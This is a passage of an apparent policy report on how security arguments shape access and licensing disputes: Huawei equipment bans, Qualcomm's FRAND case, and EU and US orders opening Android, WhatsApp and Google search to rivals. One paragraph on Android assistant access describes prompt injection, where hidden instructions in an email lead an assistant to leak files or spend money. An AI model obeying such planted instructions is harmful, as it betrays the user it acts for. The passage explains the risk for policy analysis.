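The 2020 law also required smaller carriers that received federal subsidies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, much of which rural companies had bought because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse them. In 2022 the FCC put the full cost at $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided, so it could promise each carrier only about 40% of its approved costs. In 2024 the FCC told Congress that roughly 40% of the participants could not finish without more money. That December, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid by auctioning radio spectrum. By then, four years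 after the first appropriation, most participants had not finished, and equipment that officials considered an unacceptable risk had stayed in use, mainly for lack of money.

### Britain's attempt to test Huawei's equipment

Britain allowed Huawei into its networks and inspected the company's products. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where its own security-cleared employees examined its equipment, supervised by British intelligence. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior intelligence official published annual reports.

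The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, which any hacker could exploit. But the inspectors could not confirm that the source code they had examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei could not reliably rebuild identical software from it. After years of inspection, officials still could not rule out deliberate sabotage.

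In January 2020 the government excluded Huawei from the sensitive core of the network, where operators control traffic and customer data, and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In the earlier model, inspection was meant to lower the probability of an incident, *p*, and these partial limits to lower the harm, *H*, if one happened.

The compromise lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from many chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products redesigned around other components. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Britain's ban is weak evidence about whether partial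 limits can work, because it came after American sanctions had made British safeguards much harder to apply, not after inspections had uncovered a plot.

### Protectionism or real risk

Simple protectionism does not explain the bans on Huawei's network equipment well. No American company made comparable equipment on a large scale, and Huawei's main rivals in mobile networks were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. The bans raised costs for American and British operators. The American trade group's objection to the interconnection ban suggests that domestic carriers did not expect to profit from it.

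However, a government can gain from a refusal in other ways. In May 2019 President Trump said that Huawei could become part of a trade deal with China, which is odd if its equipment was too dangerous to accept whatever China offered in return. In December 2025 the FCC added new drones made in any foreign country to the equipment list. The next month it temporarily exempted drones that met American content rules. The charge of protectionism is much stronger here, because where a drone's parts come from is only indirect evidence of whether a hostile government can control it.

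The danger is real. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other carriers. The hackers needed no American licence, and they exploited known weaknesses in equipment that included routers from the American company Cisco. The breach supports the officials' view of what China's government wants, but weakens the claim that excluding Chinese companies would stop Chinese spying. A ban prevents China's government from gaining access by secretly ordering a Chinese carrier to help, but it does not fix badly maintained American networks. The money for removing Huawei's equipment was not available to repair them.

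## National security arguments in patent licensing

The American ban on Huawei's equipment did not cover its patents. A phone with no Huawei parts may still use methods that Huawei patented and that the 4G or 5G standard requires, so its maker can owe Huawei a royalty. Security arguments came up in patent licensing several times between 2018 and 2020, nearly always to protect an American patent owner or weaken a Chinese one. Patent owners hardly ever argued that a licence was too dangerous to grant.

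### Refusing without saying no

Standards bodies ask patent owners for a FRAND promise (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms) because an owner that could choose its licensees could block other companies from using the standard, as Judge Callahan explains in the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Mair's *Taking Technological Infrastructure Seriously* (2016) calls the result "quasi-open access", in which anyone may use the technology at a privately negotiated price.

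An owner that has made the promise seldom refuses a company a license. Instead, it asks for a royalty that the company considers too high, then makes the dispute expensive to continue, usually by seeking an injunction, a court order to stop selling the product. A phone uses thousands of patents, but infringing one can be enough to stop its sale. A maker that sells €100 million of phones a month in one country would rather overpay by several million than leave the market during the litigation.

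American courts rarely grant injunctions on standard-essential patents, because since 2006 they have had to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. Some patent owners instead go to the US International Trade Commission, which can stop infringing products at the border. In 2013 it ordered an import ban on some older iPhones and iPads over a Samsung patent covered by a FRAND promise. The Obama administration vetoed the ban, the first such veto since 1987, partly because of the bargaining power it would have given Samsung. A patent owner that also makes a component can withhold the component as well.

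The European Court of Justice set rules for this kind of bargaining in *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015). Huawei owned a patent essential to 4G, and ZTE was selling equipment that used it without paying. After months of fruitless talks Huawei sought an injunction in Düsseldorf, and the German court asked whether that could be an abuse of a dominant position. The European court's answer was that a dominant owner bound by a FRAND promise should go through these steps:

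1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, stating the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The user replies promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a specific written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides a bank guarantee or deposit to cover its use of the patent, and keeps accounts of that use.

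The patent owner can seek an injunction if the user stalls. It can sue for money at any time, and the user can still dispute whether the patent is valid or essential. Critics say such limits on injunctions amount to courts setting prices. Mair thinks they make private deals more likely, because both sides have to reveal information they would otherwise withhold. But a user can also exploit the procedure to delay payment, and German courts have since looked closely at whether the user really wanted a licence.

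None of the steps in the licensing negotiation lets the patent owner object that the user is dangerous. The dispute is about money, and a deposit covers most of the owner's risk during the dispute. A frontier developer could use the same timetable of written offers and reasons, but it would have to vet a customer before making an offer, because no deposit would make up for an attack by that customer on a hospital.

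### Qualcomm's licences and its chips

Qualcomm owns many of the patents that mobile standards require. It also sells modem chips, which connect phones to the network. From 2006 to 2016 it had over 90% of the market for chips using CDMA, a 3G technology, and from 2011 to 2016 it had at least 70% of the market for chips in premium 4G phones. Its patent licensing business made up about two-thirds of the company's value.

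Qualcomm licensed phone makers, not rival chip makers, and charged a percentage of the phone's price. Patent law gave it a reason not to license rivals, because authorising the sale of an item ends the owner's patent rights in that item, a rule known as exhaustion. If Qualcomm had licensed a rival's chips, phone makers could have bought them without owing Qualcomm anything for its patents. Instead, it promised not to enforce its patents against rivals that sold only to phone makers with a Qualcomm licence. The rivals had to report on their supply deals, so Qualcomm knew who their customers were.

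A company that disputes a FRAND royalty can normally keep selling its products while a court decides. Under Qualcomm's "no license, no chips" policy, a phone maker in a royalty dispute risked losing chips that it could not buy elsewhere.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, sued Qualcomm in January 2017. Its main theory was that Qualcomm used its chip monopoly to extract inflated royalties, which acted as a tax on rivals. Suppose a phone maker will spend $30 on a chip and a patent licence, and the patents are worth $5. A rival can then charge up to $25 for its chip. If Qualcomm raises the royalty to $8, the rival can charge only $22, and if its chip costs $23 to make, it drops out. Qualcomm could sell a chip that also cost $23 to make for $22 and more than recover the $1 loss through the royalty.

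The example also shows a weakness in the theory. The phone maker pays Qualcomm the same $8 whichever chip it buys, so an equally efficient rival drops out only if Qualcomm sells its own chip below cost. The FTC's case was not based on below-cost pricing.

Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019 after a ten-day trial. She found that Qualcomm had threatened phone makers' chip supply to win better licensing terms. Her evidence included a Qualcomm document saying that refusing to license competitors would "reduce [their] customer base and ability to invest in future products". She also found that Qualcomm had shut out rivals by paying Apple to use only Qualcomm chips.

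Her injunction applied worldwide. Qualcomm had to stop making chip sales depend on a patent licence and let customers renegotiate their licences without a threat to their supply. It also had to offer rival chip makers full licences on FRAND terms.

### The Defense Department speaks up for Qualcomm

Qualcomm asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend those two parts of the order during its appeal, and the Justice Department supported Qualcomm against the FTC. The department's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) came with sworn declarations from two officials. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, wrote that any measure that inappropriately limited Qualcomm's technological leadership or ability to invest could harm national security, "even in the short-term".

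Lord was concerned about supply because Qualcomm held classified contracts, was the only supplier on some projects, and made products used in military radio and tracking systems. She thought it would be impossible to replace in the short term. She was also concerned about China, and described leadership in 5G standards as a zero-sum game in which Huawei and others would fill any gap that Qualcomm left. Chinese companies might then shape networks around the world, with a risk of espionage. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, added that Qualcomm chips ran in control systems and emergency communication devices that protected the department's facilities. He warned that Chinese gains over the next two years might be irreversible.

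The officials had good reason to worry about Huawei's growing role in 5G. But the order would have endangered the country only if fair royalties sharply cut Qualcomm's revenue, the company responded by cutting research, and it lost its place in the standards bodies as a result. The officials did not quantify any of these effects in either declaration. The order also did not stop Qualcomm from selling to the Pentagon.

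The *Opposition of the Federal Trade Commission to Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) disputes the national security argument's premise that lower royalties would force Qualcomm to cut research. From 2015 to 2017, Qualcomm spent $16.2 billion on research and development and $25.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It could have absorbed a large drop in royalties by paying shareholders less, without cutting research. The order also left it free to collect royalties that reflected the value of its patents.

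The FTC contrasted the declarations with a 2008 Supreme Court case about naval exercises, in which officers had described in concrete terms how an injunction would hamper training against submarines. It also quoted a speech given in China ten weeks earlier, in which a Justice Department official criticised using antitrust law for "supporting national champions" or "enhancing national security".

The FTC's broader reply was that national security arguments do not belong in an antitrust case, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public interest. If every remedy that reduced Qualcomm's profits counted as a threat to security, it argued, Qualcomm would be immune from antitrust law, and only Congress can grant immunity. If the government wanted to subsidise Qualcomm at the expense of its rivals and American consumers, it could use "proper political channels". As with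 AT&T, the Defense Department was asking others to pay for a supplier it valued.

However, a court told to ignore security altogether could issue an order that did real damage, and judges normally consider the public interest when deciding whether to issue an injunction. *Qualcomm Courts Must Fully Weigh DOJ Natl Security Claim*, an article circulated by a group that backed Qualcomm, argues for considering security when shaping a remedy. Doing so in this case would have required a hearing with evidence about particular parts of the order. The Justice Department asked Koh for a hearing on remedies before she ruled, but she did not hold one. The FTC said the trial had already covered remedies.

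### A stay, a reversal and no test of the claim

In August 2019, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, three Ninth Circuit judges suspended the two disputed parts of the order. They found serious questions about whether Qualcomm had an antitrust duty to license its rivals, and thought that renegotiated contracts would be hard to undo if Qualcomm won its appeal. On the public interest, they noted that the two departments considered the injunction a threat to national security and that "the government itself is divided", but did not assess whether the departments were right.

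The security claim therefore had some effect even though nobody examined it. It was probably not decisive, since the legal doubts were serious on their own. But the FTC would ordinarily speak for the public interest in its own case, and two declarations were enough to help create a disagreement between agencies about it.

A week later, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Brief of the United States of America as Amicus Curiae* (2019), asking the court to throw out the judgment. According to the OECD secretariat, the department argued that Koh had failed to consider national security, a public interest of "the highest order".

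Both sides also made security arguments outside the courtroom. In *The Qualcomm Case and U.S. National Security*, hosted by a group that opposed Qualcomm, Kattan blamed "a horde of lobbyists and consultants" for the story that the case was a gift to Huawei. CCIA (2019), a technology trade association, told the Ninth Circuit that the security concerns were meritless. Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, argued that November that Qualcomm's monopoly was itself the danger because it left the country reliant on a single supplier, a claim that also went untested.

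The Ninth Circuit reversed Koh's ruling in August 2020 on ordinary antitrust grounds. The *Aspen Skiing* exception applies only when a firm ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement, sacrifices short-term profit to exclude competitors, and refuses a rival something it sells to similar customers. The judges found none of these, and the FTC had by then conceded that the exception did not apply. The only evidence of earlier licences to chip makers was an email from 1999, seven years before Qualcomm had a monopoly. Licensing phone makers was more profitable than licensing chip makers, and Qualcomm treated all rival chip makers alike.

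The judges also held that a royalty charged on every phone did not favour Qualcomm's chips. Even if Qualcomm had overcharged phone makers, that would have harmed customers outside the chip markets at issue. If Qualcomm had broken its FRAND promises, the remedy was in contract or tort law.

Judge Koh ruled in 2018 that Qualcomm's promises to two American standards bodies obliged it to license rival chip makers as well as phone makers. The Ninth Circuit set the ruling aside without deciding whether it was correct. A promise or statute that grants access to "all applicants" may likewise leave unclear whether direct competitors are included, so the drafters of an access duty for frontier models would need to state whether it covers them.

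The FTC (2020) asked for a rehearing in September. The court refused, and the FTC did not petition the Supreme Court before the deadline in March 2021.

Nobody tested the security claim in court. Lord and Everett signed their declarations months after the trial, so no lawyer cross-examined them, and no judge asked who wrote the declarations, as Judge Greene had asked about the Defense Department's study of AT&T. The order's effects also provided little evidence about the claim, because the disputed parts were in force for only about three months before the Ninth Circuit suspended them, probably too short a time to affect Qualcomm's research or its place in the standards bodies. Qualcomm's later success in 5G does not show what would have happened if it had lost.

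### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

Lord's declaration cited an earlier decision as support. In November 2017 Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, made a hostile bid for Qualcomm that eventually stood at about $117 billion. In January 2018 Qualcomm asked for a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies that examines foreign takeovers for security risks. President Trump blocked the takeover on 12 March.

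Broadcom had no known tie to a hostile government, ran much of its business from California and was already moving its legal home to the United States. According to the FTC, a Treasury letter cited classified concerns and Broadcom's relationships with unnamed foreign parties. The letter also said Broadcom would probably change Qualcomm's business model and cut its research spending.

The last concern, about research, does not depend on the buyer's nationality. An American buyer with the same plans would have posed the same risk, but CFIUS could not have reviewed the purchase. A foreign buyer's hidden partners are a more conventional security risk, but the public cannot judge the classified evidence for it, and the law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings.

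The Justice Department then used the decision to support Qualcomm in the antitrust case, although no one had repeated the security analysis for that purpose. CFIUS had reviewed a change of owner, not the licensing practices that Koh condemned, and the FTC pointed out that the Treasury letter did not address those practices.

### Huawei's patents and the standards bodies

Some American politicians wanted to limit a patent owner's rights on security grounds. In June 2019, Huawei's request that Verizon pay more than $1 billion to use over 230 patents became public. Days later, Senator Marco Rubio proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have stopped companies on certain government watch lists, including Huawei, from suing over American patents.

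The amendment would have ended Huawei's ability to collect patent royalties in the United States by preventing it from suing companies that didn't pay. It would not have prevented spying, because paying for a patent doesn't give its owner access to a network. The best security argument for the amendment applied Lord's reasoning about Qualcomm to Huawei. Royalties fund research, which brings influence over standards, so cutting off Huawei's royalties would reduce its influence. But China could have done the same to American patent owners, and Qualcomm earned more than half its revenue there.

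The WTO's intellectual property treaty has a security exception in nearly the same words as its treaties on goods and services. In June 2020 a panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar. Saudi measures had kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its rights, and Saudi authorities had not prosecuted a pirate service that copied its programmes. The panel accepted that the restriction on hiring lawyers was plausibly related to security, but not the failure to prosecute. An American law closing the courts to Huawei might therefore have survived, if a panel had agreed that there was an emergency between the United States and China.

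Congress did not adopt Rubio's amendment. Huawei sued Verizon in February 2020. In March 2021 it announced that it would charge phone makers no more than $2.50 per 5G phone, and in July it settled with Verizon. American law thus kept Huawei's equipment out of the country while letting the company earn money from its patents there.

Export controls also made it harder for American companies to help set technical standards. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American goods or technology without a licence. Standards bodies rely on engineers from competing companies, including Huawei, to explain and criticise one another's proposals. American companies could not tell whether a technical explanation at such a meeting counted as an illegal export, and some held back. Huawei's engineers were not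 constrained in this way, so a rule meant to contain the company risked giving it more influence over standards.

In June 2020 the US Department of Commerce let American companies share certain technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop or revise a standard. The exception covered only less sensitive technology, and sales to Huawei stayed restricted. In 2022 the department extended it to other organisations on its Entity List. Limiting what people may share, and for what purpose, is a narrower restriction than keeping one company out of the discussion. The compromise also works because standards bodies publish their results, so Huawei would soon have seen most of the material anyway.

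### How often security has stopped a licence

Outright refusals to license on security grounds are rare, and none of the major disputes over standard-essential patents centered on one. In the episodes above, officials cited security to resist a remedy against Qualcomm and to protect the company from a takeover, and one senator wanted to use security grounds to take away Huawei's right to sue. The 2020 export rule removed an obstacle to cooperation.

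Security arguments can also favour those who need a licence. In 2021 Britain opened a security review of Nvidia's plan to buy Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia's competitors license. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022 after competition authorities objected, so the case does not show whether the security concern alone would have stopped it.

More recent arguments have mostly concerned who may challenge a patent. In October 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office resumed requiring anyone who asks it to cancel a patent to name every party behind the challenge, and gave the involvement of foreign governments as one reason. The rule can help a patent owner by exposing or deterring a challenger, but it does not let the owner refuse a licence. The OECD secretariat's May 2026 survey of security arguments in competition cases still used *FTC v. Qualcomm* as its example of a patent dispute.

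Refusals are rare largely because patents are published, so a licence gives permission to use an invention without passing on secret knowledge. Refusing one would cost the owner its royalty and keep no information from a hostile government. In July 2020 Qualcomm announced a long-term licence with Huawei, which agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle past royalties. At the time, Qualcomm needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell chips to Huawei, but not to license its patents.

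If the US government thinks an invention is dangerous, it can withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret before it is published. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. Providing access to a frontier model is more like selling chips than licensing patents, because the customer gains a new capability. FRAND licensing offers a tested way to argue about price, but it has almost never involved judging whether a licensee is dangerous.

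## Security limits on opening phones, messaging and search

Companies that open phones or search engines to rivals must consider whether the recipient is dangerous, a question patent owners can mostly ignore. An assistant that connects to a phone's operating system may read the owner's messages and act in the owner's name, and a search engine that receives another's data learns what people have searched for. European legislators and judges, and one American court, have recently written rules on when security justifies refusing such access, and the rules differ most in who gets to assess the danger.

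### A charging app on the car screen

Android Auto puts phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google writes a template for each type of app that may appear there. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. That September it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto.

Google replied that it could connect only media and messaging apps. When Enel asked again in December, Google cited security and the cost of developing a new template, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Enel complained to Italy's competition authority in February 2019. In October 2020 Google published a template for charging apps, but the authority still fined it more than €102 million. Google's appeal reached Italy's Council of State, which asked the European Court of Justice how EU law applied.

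In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), which lawyers call *Android Auto*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the *Bronner* condition that a facility be indispensable does not apply when a dominant firm developed its platform with a view to letting others use it. Enel would have failed that condition, because its JuicePass app could plainly survive without a place on the car screen. Under the ruling, it is enough that the platform makes the other firm's app more attractive to consumers. A refusal can harm competition even if the app and its competitors kept growing without access, which mattered because Enel already managed more than 60% of Italy's charging points.

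Vandenborre, Frese and two colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2025) conclude in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* that a dominant firm probably breaks the law if it opens an asset to others and later hinders some of them. A firm that keeps an asset for its own use is still in a much stronger legal position. The ruling therefore gives a cautious firm a reason never to open its platform.

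The judgment's security exception is narrow. Google could refuse if it had no template for that type of app and building one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if other technical reasons made the connection impossible. Otherwise, Google must build the template within a reasonable time, and it may charge a price that reflects the actual cost and its right to benefit from the work. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) notes that a dominant platform may therefore have to create technical information that does not yet exist.

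This test requires a firm to tie the danger to a particular connection, which a general warning about outsiders can hardly do. Google weakened its claim by changing its reasons within months and publishing a template 25 months after Enel's request. The later template doesn't prove that one would have been safe in 2018, but it suggests the security problem was solvable. The Italian court later upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*. The European judges ruled more than six years after Enel first asked.

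### "Strictly necessary and proportionate"

The European Union's 2022 *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) avoids much of this delay because regulators designate gatekeepers in advance, so nobody has to prove dominance each time. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to let other companies connect, free of charge, to the hardware and software features its own services use.

The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop a connection from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or features, but it must justify them. A measure is not strictly necessary if a milder one would work, so the law tests for excessive restrictions, as the OECD secretariat recommends. The WTO's security exception contains no such test.

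The exception in Article 6(7) mentions only integrity, which roughly means that the system works as designed and nobody can tamper with it. Article 6(4), on outside apps and app stores, has a similar exception but separately allows settings that help users protect their security. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that wants to withhold a feature because a rival might misuse people's data therefore has to show how the misuse would damage the system itself.

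### Apple's objections

In March 2025 the European Commission issued two decisions specifying how Apple must comply with Article 6(7). One covered how iPhones connect to other companies' devices, such as smartwatches and headphones. The other covered how Apple must handle developers' requests for access.

Apple had argued that the danger came from the companies requesting access. In December 2024 it said that Meta had made 15 requests for access to iPhone features, and that granting them all could let Meta read users' messages and see every call they made. After the decisions, Apple complained that it would have to give its inventions away to companies that did not face the same rules.

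The Commission rejected this kind of reasoning, according to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition-law blog. European legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusal but settled on integrity alone. A gatekeeper could not justify a restriction merely by saying that other companies could not be trusted because they were not the gatekeeper, since outsiders cannot verify a judgement about trust. Without such verification, the Commission wrote, "the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power".

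The argument is strong against security claims made as pretexts but weak when a company connects correctly and then misuses the data it receives. A watch that displays an iPhone's notifications can meet every technical requirement while its maker sells the notifications' contents to advertisers. The Commission relies on users' consent and data-protection law to prevent such misuse. Consent helps only if users understand the risk, and the law helps only if a regulator discovers the misuse.

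Apple challenged the specification decision in the EU's General Court in 2025, but a challenge does not suspend the duty to comply. In June 2026 the Commission was still publicly rejecting complaints from Apple, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* (2026).

Apple also kept some features out of the EU, including iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac. The duty covers only features that the gatekeeper itself uses, so Apple can comply by offering a feature to nobody in the EU. Its competitors then gain no access, and European customers go without the feature. Apple says it withholds such features to protect users, but a company trying to turn its customers against the law could give the same explanation.

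### Opening Android to other assistants

About 60% of European mobile users have an Android phone. Google's assistant, Gemini, can use parts of the operating system that assistants installed by the user mostly cannot. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 of these features, which it describes in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). They fall into four groups:

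- **Invocation.** A user can start a rival assistant by voice or by holding down the home button.
- **Context.** The assistant can draw on the screen, sensors and data stored by other apps.
- **Actions.** It can send a message, change a setting or operate another app.
- **Resources.** It can run models on the phone and keep working in the background.

Access must be free and as effective as Google's own, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. Google has until 1 August 2027 to do most of the work, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

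Screen automation shows why this worries security specialists. An assistant can read a shopping list in a hidden window, then order the items in a supermarket's app. But it may also read an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions and mistake them for its user's wishes. If it can operate other apps, it might then send private files to the attacker or spend the user's money. Gemini is exposed to the same attack, so the security case against a rival assistant depends on whether the rival's defences are weaker.

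The Commission allowed Google to set eligibility conditions for five features: screen automation, actions that other apps make available, control of system settings, central access to apps' stored data, and suggestions based on the user's context. The conditions must be objective and concern privacy, security and integrity, and Google may not add commercial requirements. Live access to the microphone, camera and screen is not on the list, so only consent rules protect users there, although such access is at least as intrusive.

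An assistant that wants the five restricted features will have to go through these steps:

1. By 1 February 2027 Google publishes draft conditions, and the Commission and other companies comment on them.
2. By 1 May 2027 Google publishes the final conditions and starts taking applications.
3. Google or an independent certifier assesses the assistant within four weeks of its application.
4. A certified assistant may use the features, with the user's consent, as Google releases them.

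Wolters Kluwer's commentary argues that these steps return control to Google. Google writes the detailed conditions, approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. The Commission did not define how strong that evidence must be. Most of the features that require certification are ones a rival needs to match Gemini.

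Some conditions are also hard to test. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with new vulnerabilities. A telephone maker could measure its product against the electrical limits published under Part 68, but an AI developer will have to persuade its competitor that it has been careful enough. Another condition requires advanced reasoning capabilities, which have no obvious link to security. It may help to distinguish AI assistants from ordinary apps, which apply through a separate process.

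The commentary finds this hard to reconcile with the Apple decision, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who deserves access. It suggests that the Commission considers assistants that act for their users more dangerous than watches and headphones. That seems right, because an assistant with wide permissions can do more damage, and more quickly, than a device that displays notifications. The greater danger justifies strict vetting, but it doesn't explain why Google should do the vetting. The Commission itself could have named the certifiers or the appeal body.

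The four-week limit prevents Google from delaying a competitor for a year, but it is short for a serious security examination. The Commission will supervise the programme. Its April draft would have had Google supply public versions of all its implementation reports, but under the final decision most reports become public only if the Commission asks for them.

### The cyber-risk objection and the replies

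*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, opposes the April draft, arguing that forcing Google to grant system-level access creates a cybersecurity risk. It says the draft was designed for conversational assistants and had no way to revise access rights once those assistants became agents that act without constant supervision. It also warns that the decisions could strengthen American complaints that European digital rules discriminate against US companies.

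EPICENTER would give every assistant the same access as an ordinary app. Deeper access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The July decision adopted a similar division between open and restricted features but put Google in charge of certification. Under EPICENTER's proposal, the certifier would be independent of the assistants' competitors. The drawback is that most of the Act applies only from December 2027, four months after the Android deadline.

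By contrast, the think tank Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), published two weeks before the final decision, calls the draft "substantive and well-targeted". It argues that the draft identifies the access points an assistant needs to work properly and requires Google to share them with qualifying rivals on equivalent terms. This argument mainly concerns competition. On security, the Commission replies that users choose which assistants to install and what each may see, that European privacy and security laws still apply, and that Google may protect the integrity of its system.

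EPICENTER is right that each additional assistant with deep access gives attackers another target, and consent is weak protection against hidden instructions that the user never sees. But banning rival assistants would leave the largest target, Gemini, in place. The July decision takes the better approach of asking which assistants are safe enough. Whether Google will judge this fairly should become clearer when it publishes its draft conditions in early 2027.

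### The price of staying on WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Some AI developers used it to offer general-purpose assistants that people could message like any other contact. On 15 October 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that it would ban these assistants. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

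Meta said the chatbots strained systems not designed for them. This concern is closer to AT&T's warnings about overloaded lines than to a fear of attackers. But Meta banned every general-purpose assistant regardless of its traffic, though a traffic limit would have dealt with the strain more directly.

The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December and told Meta in February that it was considering an emergency order. On 4 March Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. In May it offered one free month (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

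The European Commission found that Meta's fee for access to WhatsApp was, at first sight, "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban" (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026).

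Suppose, for example, that Meta charges five cents for each reply and a keen user receives 20 replies a day. The assistant's developer would owe Meta €30 a month for that user, who may be paying nothing or perhaps €20 for a subscription. Meta AI would face no such cost. The developer could stay on WhatsApp, but it would lose money on its heaviest users.

The Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, when access was free, so it did not have to work out a fair price. It relied on the fact that Meta had developed the interface for other companies and previously opened it to them, which is the situation in which *Android Auto* relaxes the *Bronner* conditions. A regulator could not use the same remedy against a developer that had never sold access to its model, because there would be no earlier price to restore.

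This was only the second interim order under the EU's current antitrust procedure, after one against Broadcom. To issue one, the Commission needs to show only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 10% of its annual turnover. This order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Meta has said it will appeal.

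Rivals got a remedy within eight months of the ban's announcement, whereas Enel waited more than six years for the European ruling. Moving that fast would be risky if the firm had a plausible warning about dangerous uses, because the regulator would be compelling access before it had examined the evidence. In this case a mistake would have done little harm, because unwanted traffic is a nuisance that Meta can measure and the order can be withdrawn.

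### What Google must share with other search engines

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search advertising. Its main method was to pay for exclusive agreements that made it the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused, but imposed access duties, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out. They benefit "qualified competitors":

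- **The index.** Google must supply a list of the web pages in its search index, with the dates it first saw and last visited each one, a spam score and some other details. It may charge only the marginal cost.
- **User data.** It must share the data behind two of its ranking systems, which learn from what people search for and how they respond to the results. It must do this at least twice, also at marginal cost, but it keeps its algorithms.
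- **Search results.** For five years it must supply its own results for a competitor to display. They may answer at most 40% of the competitor's American queries in the first year, and the cap then falls so that competitors build their own systems.
- **Search advertisements.** It must supply these on terms no worse than those it gives other customers.

A competitor can be a search engine, a seller of search advertisements, or an AI product that mainly answers questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta included AI products to keep Google from repeating its methods in that market. In a brief, Google (2025) objected that the plaintiffs' definitions would make too many companies eligible, and asked for limits on how recipients could use the data. The judgment bars recipients from selling or sharing the datasets without permission and limits their use to search, search advertisements and AI products.

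### Who counts as a qualified competitor

A company has to satisfy five conditions to qualify:

1. It meets data-security standards that the plaintiffs have approved.
2. It agrees to regular security and privacy audits.
3. It shows that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising.
4. It poses no risk to the national security of the United States.
5. It renews its certification every year.

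Google asked for the annual renewal requirement, which the plaintiffs called red tape. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta sided with Google because an audit might discover misuse only after a rogue recipient had exposed users' data. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew without difficulty. Google's security argument also served the public, since its users would bear much of the harm from a leak.

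Google also wanted the court to decide whether an applicant met the security conditions. Mehta gave this decision to the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a large group of states) because they enforce the judgment and he did not want to become a central planner. They consult a five-member technical committee, whose work Google pays for. The Justice Department, Google and the states led by Colorado each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. No one who has worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months can be a member. The committee recommends security standards, hears complaints and can inspect Google's source code.

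The judgment does not define a risk to national security, set a standard of proof or limit the condition to foreign companies. Both sides had agreed to the condition, so nobody asked Mehta to examine it. The committee's required expertise includes software engineering, behavioural science and data security, but not intelligence or foreign policy, so it can judge an applicant's encryption better than an owner's ties to a foreign state. In practice, the Justice Department will probably make the decision.

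Google may object in court to the committee's recommendations and can therefore ask a judge to correct a mistaken grant of access. The judgment gives outside companies no rights except to submit complaints, so it gives a refused applicant no equivalent way to challenge a mistaken refusal.

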